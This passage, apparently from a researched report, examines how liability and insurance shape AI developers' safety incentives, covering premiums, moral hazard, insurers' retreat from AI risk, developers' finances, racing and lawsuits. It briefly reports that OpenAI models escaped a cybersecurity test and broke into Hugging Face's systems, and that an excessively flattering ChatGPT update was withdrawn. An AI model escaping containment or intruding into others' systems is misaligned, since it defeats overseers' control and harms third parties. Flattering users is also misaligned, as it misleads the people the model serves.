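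Suppose the developer in the running example releases one model a year, faces strict liability and insures the whole $10 billion loss at a premium equal to the insurer's expected payout. If the insurer can see which safety programme the developer runs, it charges $200 million with no programme, $100 million with the $20 million programme and $50 million with the $50 million programme. The developer's total bill for safety and insurance is lowest, at $100 million, with the $50 million programme. Insurance then replaces a one-in-two-hundred chance of losing $10 billion with a certain premium of $50 million, while the developer keeps the right incentive to spend on safety.

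If the insurer can't see the safety programme, the insured developer spends nothing on safety, as in the earlier flat-premium example. An insurer that expects this charges $200 million. A careful developer that could pay for an accident itself would do better without insurance, because its expected costs would be only $100 million. The developers most eager to buy insurance would be those that would be careless even without it, a problem called adverse selection.

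| What the insurer does | Premium | Developer's safety spending | Developer's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees every programme and prices it | $50m | $50m | $100m |
| Sees nothing and covers the whole loss | $200m | $0 | $200m |
| Can verify only the $20m programme | $100m | $20m | $120m |
| Sees nothing, but leaves the developer the first $7bn of the loss | $15m | $50m | $100m |

An insurer that can verify only the cheaper programme gives a discount only for that one, so the developer does not fund the other. The last row shows a deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays. A large deductible restores the incentive without inspection, but only for a developer that has $7 billion, and it leaves that developer with most of the risk it wanted to transfer.

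### Fuel tanks

Some of the best evidence that premiums can change behaviour comes from underground fuel tanks at American petrol stations, which can leak and contaminate water supplies. More than 30 states run funds that help owners pay to clean up leaks, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*. These funds rarely charge owners of risky tanks more.

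In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009) studied what happened when a state fund closed and tank owners had to buy private insurance priced by risk. They estimate that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%. In one state, this meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years and saved more than $400 million in clean-up costs and environmental harm, or roughly $130,000 per leak. Insurers had given owners a financial reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks before they failed. The published version (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) draws on 14 years of records from individual sites.

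The study compares insurance priced according to risk with cover that ignored risk, so it can't show whether insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) gives a reason to think that small firms might be more careful when insured. Fines after a leak have little effect on a firm that can declare bankruptcy, and firms may also ignore rules requiring them to manage the risk.

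Tanks are also much easier to insure than AI models. Corrosion causes most serious leaks, so insurers can tell a lot about a tank's risk from its age and construction. There are about 6,300 new leaks a year across the country, so insurers can also check their prices against experience. A frontier developer's insurer would have only a handful of clients and no past catastrophes to learn from.

### When insurance does more good than harm

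Trout proposes a two-step test for whether insurance will reduce harm on balance. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which could gain from laws that encourage AI insurance, although he states that the company didn't fund the research.

If a firm's incentives are already right before it buys cover, insurance can only preserve or weaken them. A developer that expects to pay for the whole $10 billion accident spends $50 million on safety without insurance. One with only $1 billion to pay with spends nothing, so a well-priced policy could greatly improve its behaviour. Trout lists other reasons for firms to take too little care, including overconfidence, the hope of a government rescue and the fact that competitors benefit from their safety research. He expects these problems to be worst for rare disasters that harm bystanders.

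The second step is to judge whether the insurer will do enough to overcome moral hazard. Insurers watch a few large policies more closely than thousands of small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get the most scrutiny. Specialised insurers also tend to understand their clients better. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums to reflect what it finds.

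Some of the evidence fits this pattern. Trout cites studies in which insurance sometimes worsened frequent, minor pollution but reduced large spills and tank leaks. He also cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them for possible discounts. They were already safer than average, and became 30% safer. But Trout doesn't try to estimate how large the benefits would be for AI, so his framework can identify where insurance might help but can't show that the benefits would outweigh moral hazard.

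One of his caveats matters for frontier AI. If a single insurer covered every developer under a negligence rule, it could save money by discouraging research that might prove the $50 million programme worthwhile, because courts might then demand the programme from all of its clients. Under strict liability, the insurer would pay for accidents however low the industry's standards were, so it would have more reason to raise them.

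### What cyber insurance failed to do

Insurers pay for their clients' liability, and they can reduce that liability without preventing any harm. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that after some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduced the company's risk of losing a lawsuit but also its chance of learning how to prevent the next attack.

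The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are sceptical that insurers make good regulators. One of their arguments, which Trout accepts, is that competition can discourage insurers from investing in safety. Suppose an insurer spends $80 million on research that reduces a developer's expected claims by $50 million a year. The insurer needs two years of savings to recover its money, but after one year a competitor that paid for none of the research can offer the safer developer a lower premium. Abraham and Schwarcz accept, however, that specialised insurers can be quite effective at reducing losses.

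Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff make a similar case against relying on insurance for AI safety. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) summarises their account of the cyber insurance market, in which insurers competed on price and coverage while their security requirements remained shallow and inconsistently enforced. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance more attacks.

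Cyber insurance has been profitable. American cyber insurers' claims came to only 32.4% of premiums in 2017, even though the NotPetya attack that year cost insurers about $3 billion. This is evidence that insurers can price the market as a whole, but not that their clients are careful, because an insurer can also profit by charging careless clients enough to cover their losses.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying on annual questionnaires, and they commonly require basic protections such as multi-factor authentication. AI insurers could similarly test a client's model by attacking it, which is far cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear reactor.

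He also argues that even crude premiums, based only on a company's size and how widely it uses its models, would discourage excessive risk-taking. A developer charged $200 million for each model, whatever its safety programme, would not release a carelessly built model that brought in $150 million. But it would also shelve a model that brought in the same amount and was worth releasing with the $50 million programme, because the insurer wouldn't lower the premium for the precaution. Crude premiums can therefore reduce the number of risky models without making any particular model safer.

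### Why insurers charge for doubt or leave the market

Insurers usually charge more than the expected payout. Part of the extra pays for the capital they hold in case of large claims. An insurer can cover thousands of shops against fire with modest reserves, because few will burn down in the same year. It can't spread a single $10 billion risk this way. If it had to hold the full $10 billion, and investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the premium would rise by $500 million. That is ten times the expected payout under the $50 million programme, which is $50 million.

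Insurers charge more when they don't know the odds. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) studied this ambiguity aversion in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, and Trout suggests that it protects insurers from winning business by underestimating the risk. Suppose five insurers' estimates of the chance of the $10 billion accident range from 0.1% to 0.9%, and the true figure is 0.5%. If each sets its premium at the expected loss its estimate implies, the most optimistic wins the business at $10 million and takes on an expected loss of $50 million. Insurers that understand this add a margin for error, which has to grow with the uncertainty.

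A surcharge affects whether developers buy insurance and how many models they release more than it affects their safety spending. If the insurer in the first row of the table doubled all its premiums, the developer would still choose the $50 million programme, but it would release fewer models, like the board in the earlier example that planned for the worst award. If insurance were optional, a developer that cared only about its average costs and could pay for the accident itself would not buy it.

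Insurers sometimes price rare disasters well. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious accident for every 400 years of a reactor's operation. According to Trout's 2026 article, this was within the right order of magnitude, but the latest government estimate at the time, one in every 20,000 years, was not. Insurers have done much worse with risks they hadn't considered. After paying $32.5 billion for the attacks of September 11, 2001, they restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Construction projects stalled because banks often required the cover for loans.

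Changes in the law can have a similar effect, as the US liability insurance crisis of the 1970s and 1980s showed. The market came close to collapse, most severely in the mid-1980s. Trout concludes from research on the causes that insurers need the law to be stable, or at least to change predictably, and that they struggle with harms that appear long after the policy is sold.

Individual accidents tend to average out across an insurer's clients, but a change in the law affects every client at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of owing $1 million. It expects to pay about $10 million. If courts start awarding $2 million for the same injury, it should expect to pay about $20 million, and signing up another 1,000 clients wouldn't protect it from that increase.

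Workers who breathed in asbestos fibres in the 1950s and 1960s brought mass lawsuits decades later. Their employers' insurance policies from that period often covered any harm that occurred while the policy was in force, no matter when the victim sued. By the time the workers sued, raising the premium couldn't make the employer more careful, and some of the companies no longer existed.

Unpredictable law can therefore weaken deterrence even when the average award is right. As the earlier examples showed, a risk-neutral developer that can pay every possible award still has an incentive to be careful. A developer with little money needs a well-priced insurance policy to give it that incentive, and legal uncertainty makes insurers less willing to sell one. Insurers would also gain less from using lawyers if liability were clearer. Trout notes that workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and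 1945, after workers' compensation laws had made employers' liability automatic and insurers had sent engineers into factories. Technology and working practices also changed in those years, so the whole decline can't be attributed to insurers.

### The AI insurance market in 2026

Most businesses' current policies don't mention AI, so they may cover AI losses by default. Insurers call this silent coverage. A business with such a policy pays the same premium no matter how carelessly it uses AI, as in the second row of the table.

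Insurers have begun to remove this cover. A standard clause excluding generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026. It applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers have filed to use AI exclusions and that state regulators approved over 80% of insurers' requests. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers are among those that sought approval, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

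The exclusions differ widely. One proposed by W.R. Berkley applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff could void a company's cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint. AIG obtained the right to exclude generative AI but said it had no plans to use it. Counting approvals therefore overstates how much cover has disappeared so far.

New policies that explicitly cover AI have low limits, the highest being $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS. AIUC, at the top of that range, requires clients to meet its own safety standard for AI agents and undergo outside tests every quarter. This gives clients a reason to pass the tests, but $50 million is only 0.5% of the cost of the accident in the running example.

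Frontier developers have obtained more insurance, though not nearly enough for the claims they face. OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Insurance Journal (2025), though another person familiar with the matter said the figure was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. Anthropic had already agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, five times OpenAI's reported limit. It is reportedly using some of its own funds for the settlement, but the share is unclear, according to EconoFact.

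Very few policies would help after a catastrophe. Trout thinks existing ones almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure. The largest companies in any industry can assemble at most about $20 billion of cover, so insurers could cover a $10 billion AI accident but not a $200 billion one.

Insurers particularly fear that one faulty model could harm thousands of their clients at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of insurers and AI developers, reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. Insurers also have little idea what a typical claim will cost. CSIS cites losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.

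Existing policies may also not cover new kinds of accident. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some cyber policies refer to the acts of a "user", and a policy that defines a user as an employee or contractor may not cover what an AI agent does on its own.

CSIS warns that the insurers' retreat could slow the adoption of AI, because many businesses won't take on activities they can't insure. It calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of American AI use. Its report recommends licensed bodies to verify AI systems' safety, an idea promoted by the report's funder, Fathom. Abraham and the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey are less worried. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop, as it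 did for cyber risks.

Insurers' retreat has mixed effects on safety. An exclusion returns the loss to the company that caused it. A company that can pay has more reason to be careful than it had under silent coverage, but one that can't pay still has weak incentives, and its victims go without compensation.

### Proposals to expand AI insurance

The simplest remedy is to make insurance compulsory. Trout would require the few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and would forbid insurers to exclude the disasters they usually exclude. He warns against a broad mandate with limits of around $100 million, which would mostly cover small, frequent losses.

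The table shows how different insurance mandates would affect a developer with $1 billion in assets. After the $10 billion accident, the insurer pays up to the policy limit, and the developer then loses all its assets.

| Required cover | Safety spending if the premium tracks care | Safety spending if the premium is flat |
|---|---|---|
| $100m | $0 | $0 |
| $2bn | $20m | $0 |
| $6bn | $50m | $0 |

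When the premium depends on how careful the developer is, the developer acts as if it had more to lose. The $100 million insurance mandate adds too little to matter. The $2 billion mandate raises safety spending, but not to the best level in this example. With a flat premium, no mandate has any effect, because the developer's care changes only the risk to its own $1 billion.

Trout would also stop developers from meeting the requirement through a captive, an insurance company that insures only its parent. With a captive, the premium would move from one part of the company to another, and the company would still bear the loss. Its incentives would therefore stay the same, and no outsider would check its safety measures.

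Insurers might refuse to sell the coverage the law required. The insurers Trout spoke to suggested that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of coverage, at 6% to 10% of the limit per year. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. A $300 million policy would cost an AI developer at least $18 million a year, but a developer with a 0.5% annual chance of claiming the full limit would expect to get back $1.5 million a year. Trout thinks the market would probably fail for coverage much above $500 million.

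He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer like the one nuclear utilities own, which would give each member a stake in the others' safety. Members could lend it engineers who understood the technology better than an ordinary insurer's staff. It would return any surplus to its members, giving them a reason to invest in research that reduced claims. Federal law already exempts insurers from much of antitrust law, but a mutual couldn't arbitrarily exclude a competitor.

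A mutual would have the same problems as a nuclear-style pool with only a few members, all of them rivals. If developers failed to form a mutual, Trout proposes that the government require existing insurers to cover the risk jointly. He expects that arrangement to lead to higher premiums and more hostile relations with developers.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also suggests catastrophe bonds, which raise money from investors instead of insurers. Investors earn higher interest in return for the risk of losing some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Google's parent, Alphabet, has used such bonds to insure against earthquakes.

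Catastrophe bonds could increase the amount of cover available, but they would do less for safety than a premium that changed every year. Suppose a developer issued a $1 billion bond and then cut its annual risk of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. Investors' expected loss would fall by $5 million a year, but if the interest rate was fixed, the developer would save nothing until it issued a new bond. Even then, it would save money only if investors could tell that the risk had fallen. Investors in earthquake bonds don't have to judge whether a company has become safer, because corporate carelessness doesn't cause earthquakes.

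The government could also cover losses too large for insurers. If it did so for free, developers would pay nothing for harm above their private cover, as under a liability cap, though victims would still be compensated. CSIS therefore favours layered cover, as in nuclear power. It cites an outline by Trout and colleagues in which private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would cover further losses up to the low tens of billions, and the government would cover the rest. Developers would then have a financial reason to prevent all but the largest disasters.

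CSIS recommends that Congress define in advance which events trigger the government's cover. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether a policy exclusion for acts of war applied, with about $1.4 billion at stake. They settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. A developer that expected a similar fight couldn't be sure how much of a loss it would bear.

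The government could preserve developers' incentive to avoid losses above the industry's share by charging each developer a premium for the backstop, like the tax Viscusi and Zeckhauser proposed for oil spills. As with that tax, officials would need to know how careful each developer was, which private insurers now struggle to find out.

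## How AI developers' finances and competition affect their response

Because insurance covers so little, a frontier developer would have to pay for a disaster mostly with its own money. The US government is relying partly on that threat. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

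The leading developers can pay far more than the $10 billion cost of the accident in the running example. But they are also racing one another, which the standard model of liability leaves out.

### What the developers could pay

Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it filed to go public. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments (Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more cash at the end of June (Williams (2026), *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*). The share sale in November raised $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Krudy (2026), *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The company's holdings and the sale proceeds total about $200 billion, before subtracting what it has spent since June.

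SpaceX owns the developer xAI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). SpaceX's share sale in June raised at least $75 billion (*Anthropic IPO Preview*) and valued the company at $1.77 trillion (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026).

Less is public about OpenAI, which filed confidentially for an IPO in June. It is valued at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*) and had no debt (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*). But it spent $34 billion in 2025 while taking in $13 billion in revenue (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). It therefore depends on investors to keep funding it.

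| Developer | Valuation | Known funds | $1bn of harm | $100bn of harm | $1tn of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Passed $4tn in January 2026 | More than $122bn in cash | Can pay | Can pay | Only over many years, if at all |
| SpaceX (xAI) | $1.77tn | At least $75bn raised in June | Can pay | Might have to borrow or sell shares | Can't pay |
| Anthropic | $1.5tn | About $200bn | Can pay | Can pay if its business survives | Can't pay |
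| OpenAI | $852bn | Cash not public | Can pay | Depends on investors | Can't pay |

These rough judgments suggest that the leading developers become judgment-proof when damages reach somewhere between $100 billion and several hundred billion dollars. None is judgment-proof against the $10 billion accident. People harmed by an xAI model might have more trouble collecting than the table implies if xAI is a separate subsidiary whose debts SpaceX doesn't have to pay.

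### Why a high valuation doesn't guarantee payment

A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Its valuation fell by about $260 billion in a few hours, while its cash stayed the same.

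A developer can turn some of its valuation into cash by selling new shares, but it would have to do so after the disaster. Suppose investors decide that the disaster has reduced a $1.5 trillion company's value to $400 billion, before damages. If the company owes $100 billion, it will still be worth $300 billion after paying, so investors may well supply the money. If it owes $1 trillion, new investors' money would go to the victims, so nobody will buy the shares.

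If a developer went bankrupt, victims would also have to share its assets with other creditors. Anthropic has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing capacity and can't cancel $441 billion (70%) of that, according to Tully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its total commitments at roughly $800 billion. For example, if a bankrupt developer had $200 billion in cash and owed victims $100 billion and computing suppliers $300 billion, and all the claims had equal priority, each creditor would get 50 cents on the dollar. Victims would receive $50 billion, even though the developer had twice as much cash as it owed them.

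Futurism reported in October 2026 that Character.AI, a companion chatbot company once worth more than $1 billion, had declared bankruptcy. In December, the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, with a bid of over $32 million, or about 3% of $1 billion. Sales of this kind usually leave old claims with the bankrupt company, so the service can continue under a new owner while people it has already harmed share the bankrupt company's remaining assets.

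A developer's valuation still matters for deterrence, because shareholders lose it if the company fails. Suppose a developer with $200 billion in cash and a $1.5 trillion valuation could cause $1 trillion of harm, and spending another $1 billion on safety would cut the chance of this from 0.4% to 0.2%. The spending would prevent $2 billion of expected harm. It would reduce the developer's expected cash payments by only $400 million, but would reduce shareholders' expected losses by up to $3 billion. If managers count the whole valuation, they will spend the $1 billion.

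Even such managers would have no financial reason to pay for a system that reduced a $3 trillion disaster to a $2 trillion one, because either would bankrupt the company.

### What a race changes

In the running example, the $50 million safety programme leaves the developer $20 million better off than the $20 million programme. If the larger programme delayed a release and the delay cost more than $20 million in profit, the developer would choose the smaller one. For a large company, even a short delay could cost that much. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which comes to about $20 million of profit a day.

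A rival gains much of what the developer loses from a delay, so the developer counts a cost that society mostly doesn't bear. A larger potential harm makes waiting more attractive. If the accident would do $100 billion of harm and the developer could pay for it, the better programme would be worth a delay costing up to $470 million, or a little over three weeks of profit at Anthropic's rate.

Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Ortutay, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, and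 that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve AI. A company that believes it will fail if it falls behind has little reason to fear a lawsuit, because the worst a lawsuit could do is also make it fail.

A developer loses less business from a delay if its rivals have to wait too. Liability could make them all wait if it applied to them equally, but a developer with little money to pay damages, or one beyond the reach of the courts, could still release its product and win customers from those that waited.

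Competition also discourages safety research that others can copy, which Trout notes has large upfront costs. Suppose a $60 million project would reduce expected harm by $20 million at each of five developers. The project is worth $100 million to society, but a developer that pays for it alone reduces its own expected liability by only $20 million, so it won't fund the project unless the others share the cost.

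An accident at one AI developer can also hurt the others. Ortutay reports that Anthropic, in its filing, warns investors about a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI, even if Anthropic's own models do no harm. If an accident cost four rivals $5 billion each in lost business, the developer responsible would have no financial reason to consider their $20 billion in losses, because the rivals generally couldn't sue for them. This shared risk gives developers a reason to monitor one another, as nuclear utilities did after Three Mile Island. But a developer might also gain customers from a disgraced competitor, which weakens that reason.

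Some developers may not simply minimise costs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and a stated public benefit. Trustees with no financial stake generally elect most of its board. Anthropic could therefore spend more on safety than liability alone would justify. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to do so, and a company selling shares has reason to reassure investors about costs.

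### When liability lowers safety investment

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supplier that provides AI to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in their chatbots. A chatbot could give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The supplier first chooses how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies then decide how much safety training to add, and finally they compete for customers.

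An agency's cost per unit sold is

*a + b/N^β*

where *N* is the total amount of safety training, counting the supplier's general training at less than its full volume. Training reduces the accident costs in *b* but not the costs in *a*, and *β* measures how quickly it works.

At first only the agencies pay for accidents. The supplier still invests in safety because agencies will pay more for a safer model, but it may invest too little since bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. The agencies generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants lower costs than its competitors.

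Tsoy then makes the supplier liable too. This adds *b′*, which safety training can reduce, and *a′*, which it can't. If *w* is the cost of running the model and the highest price any customer would pay is 1, the incentive to invest changes from being proportional to *(1 − a − w)b* to being proportional to

*(1 − a − a′ − w)(b + b′)*

The second bracket grows because there are more accident costs to avoid. The first bracket shrinks because liability makes the product less profitable, so the businesses sell less and each safety improvement applies to fewer sales.

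Suppose the highest price is $1, *1 − a − w* is 50 cents and *b* is 2 cents. Multiplying them gives an incentive of 100.

| Liability added to the supplier | Calculation | Incentive to invest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 × 2 | 100 |
| 1 cent that training can reduce, 5 cents that it can't | 45 × 3 | 135 |
| 0.1 cents that training can reduce, 10 cents that it can't | 40 × 2.1 | 84 |

The result therefore depends on how much of the new liability developers are assumed to be able to remove by spending on safety. Damages for accidents that better training would have prevented encourage that spending, but legal costs discourage it if the lawsuits would be filed however safe the model was.

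Tsoy finds that if a law only moves existing liability from the agencies to the supplier, the supplier charges higher fees and safety investment stays the same. This assumes that they can bargain over safety as well as price, and that both can pay for an accident. Companies do move liability by contract. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to cover some other parties' losses without any cap. But if an agency can't pay for an accident, making a supplier that can pay liable raises the total the two expect to pay, which could increase safety investment.

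Tsoy's model applies to frequent, small errors and explicitly excludes catastrophes. It also leaves out bankruptcy and the risk of losing customers by releasing a product late. Tsoy argues that adding rival suppliers would lower fees without changing safety investment, but in that extension rivals improve customers' bargaining position and don't race to release first. The model is therefore useful for analyzing bad chatbot advice, but much less so for analyzing a race to build the most capable system.

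### Changes at OpenAI and Character.AI

Both companies changed their products after families sued over users' deaths, but the lawsuits were rarely the only pressure on them.

| Date | Change | Lawsuits | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds warnings and stricter limits for minors | A mother sues the same week over her 14-year-old son's suicide | National news coverage |
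| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | Two Texas families sue a few days earlier | Texas's attorney general opens an investigation |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering | None yet over a user's death | Public complaints from users |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sue in August | A letter from 44 attorneys general, a federal inquiry and a Senate hearing |
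| November 2025 | Character.AI bars minors from open-ended chats | Several cases are pending | The federal inquiry and a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors |

The evidence that lawsuits prompted safety measures is strongest for OpenAI's parental controls. OpenAI published its plans for helping users in distress on August 26, the day the Raines sued, and a week later it promised parental controls within a month. But the money at stake in one lawsuit can't explain the speed of the response, since an award of $100 million would have been less than three days of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The company had more to fear from the publicity and from the lawsuits that might follow.

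OpenAI also had an unusual reason to listen to regulators, because it was trying to restructure and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could obstruct the plan. On September 5, they wrote to the company about the deaths. OpenAI could also reverse a decision within days because of complaints alone, as it did with the flattering update.

Lawsuits explain less of Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors than pressure from the press, regulators and legislators does. The company announced the ban a year after the first lawsuit but only one day after senators introduced a related bill. The announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators. Because families are suing the company, it has a reason not to credit the lawsuits, but the timing supports its account. The lawsuits probably mattered indirectly, because journalists and legislators drew much of their evidence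 from them.

Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the families' cases. Character.AI later went bankrupt, but it had also lost its founders and shut teenagers out of its main product, so the bankruptcy isn't clear evidence that liability closes companies.

### Anthropic's copyright settlement

Anthropic's largest known legal payment shows how a developer responds to a claim it might not be able to pay, although the case was about copyright rather than safety. The company downloaded millions of pirated books in 2021 and 2022, and authors sued in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on books was lawful but that building a library of pirated copies was not.

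US copyright law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. The eventual settlement covered about 482,000 works, so the possible total ranged from roughly $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic had just raised $13 billion from investors when it agreed in September 2025, three months before the trial, to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. The payment was about $3,000 per work, or 2% of the maximum.

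The range of possible awards was public, but the maximum was 200 times the minimum, so the law offered little predictability in practice. Fear of a ruinous award probably explains the $1.5 billion settlement, since no regulator was demanding one and bad publicity alone is unlikely to have cost that much.

Anthropic began changing how it obtained books months before the authors sued. Alsup found that the company had become less willing, for legal reasons, to train on pirated copies, and in early 2024 it hired someone to acquire books in other ways. It went on to buy and scan millions of them. The general risk of liability, rather than this lawsuit, seems to have prompted the change.

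Anthropic's growth then made the payment much easier to afford. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that the company paid a $450 million instalment in August 2026. That was less than 0.4% of its cash in June. A young developer may take risks when it has little to lose and pay for them when it is rich, so its incentives depend on whether it expects to survive that long.

### What developers spend on safety

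Outsiders can see the product changes in these cases, but they mostly can't see a frontier developer's most important precautions. US accounting rules require a listed company to report its research and development costs, but not the share that goes to safety. Nobody can tell from OpenAI's total 2025 spending of $34 billion whether it spent $300 million or $3 billion on safety.

Developers' promises are a less reliable guide to their safety spending than records of what they spent. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much.

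Long risk disclosures don't fill the gap either. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic's filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to anyone other than investors.

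Without spending figures, researchers can't test the central prediction of the economics of liability on the AI developers that matter most. Suppose a developer adds parental controls after a lawsuit and pays for them by cutting its tests for dangerous cyber abilities. The company would look more careful to outsiders, even though its total safety spending hadn't changed and the risk of a catastrophe might have risen.

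Even developers that reported their safety spending honestly would need a common definition of it. Training a chatbot to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a developer could double its reported safety budget by relabelling such work as safety. Figures for narrower activities, such as the staff and computing time used to test for dangerous abilities before each release, would be harder to inflate. Researchers could compare these figures before and after a change in the law, as Akey and Appel did with factories' efforts to reduce pollution.

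## Proposals to limit AI developers' liability in return for safety duties

Outsiders can't see what a frontier developer spends on safety, so a court has to reconstruct it after something goes wrong. Several proposals would instead set safety duties in advance and protect developers that meet them from some or all lawsuits. Lawyers call this protection a safe harbour or conditional immunity.

### The argument for the exchange

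The case for a safe harbour rests on four claims: open-ended lawsuits are unpredictable, juries are poor judges of technical care, developers can budget for duties they know about, and legislators can reserve protection for developers that meet those duties. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues much of this case in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

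Ball points out that most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they leave few precedents, and that courts have awarded very different sums for similar harms. The lack of precedent is hard to dispute for frontier AI, because courts have decided almost nothing about catastrophes. But this is a reason to make liability clearer, which legislators could do without removing it. Ball himself thinks that reforms such as damages caps and stricter rules on scientific evidence have made tort law more predictable.

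Ball also objects that judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first real AI safety standards, in whichever cases happened to come up. In Viscusi's experiments, mock jurors punished companies for weighing risk against cost, which supports this worry. Yet the mock jurors in Kahneman and colleagues' experiments largely agreed about how badly a company had behaved and differed mainly over the dollar amount. Under strict liability, judges and juries would not need to set safety standards.

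Ball also objects to making developers pay for their customers' misuse. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company, and nobody would sue a power company because a criminal used electricity. He argues that AI will underlie so much human activity that a developer liable for misuse would have to pay for "the negative externalities of civilization itself".

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a phone company doesn't listen to calls and could do little to prevent fraud even if it had to pay for it. A developer that runs its own model can block requests to write a computer worm, and Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only developers can take primary responsibility. Liability can therefore lead such developers to prevent some misuse. The comparison better fits a developer that publishes its model's weights, since it can't monitor what users do afterwards.

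Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85% under the vaccine injury programme. But his proposal includes no compensation fund. Someone who lost their savings because a criminal misused a certified developer's model could sue only the criminal.

Developers can budget for known duties, but many of the duties for frontier AI aren't known yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, objects that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. A legislature that granted immunity today would give developers definite protection from liability in return for duties that nobody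 has fully worked out.

### What the protection depends on

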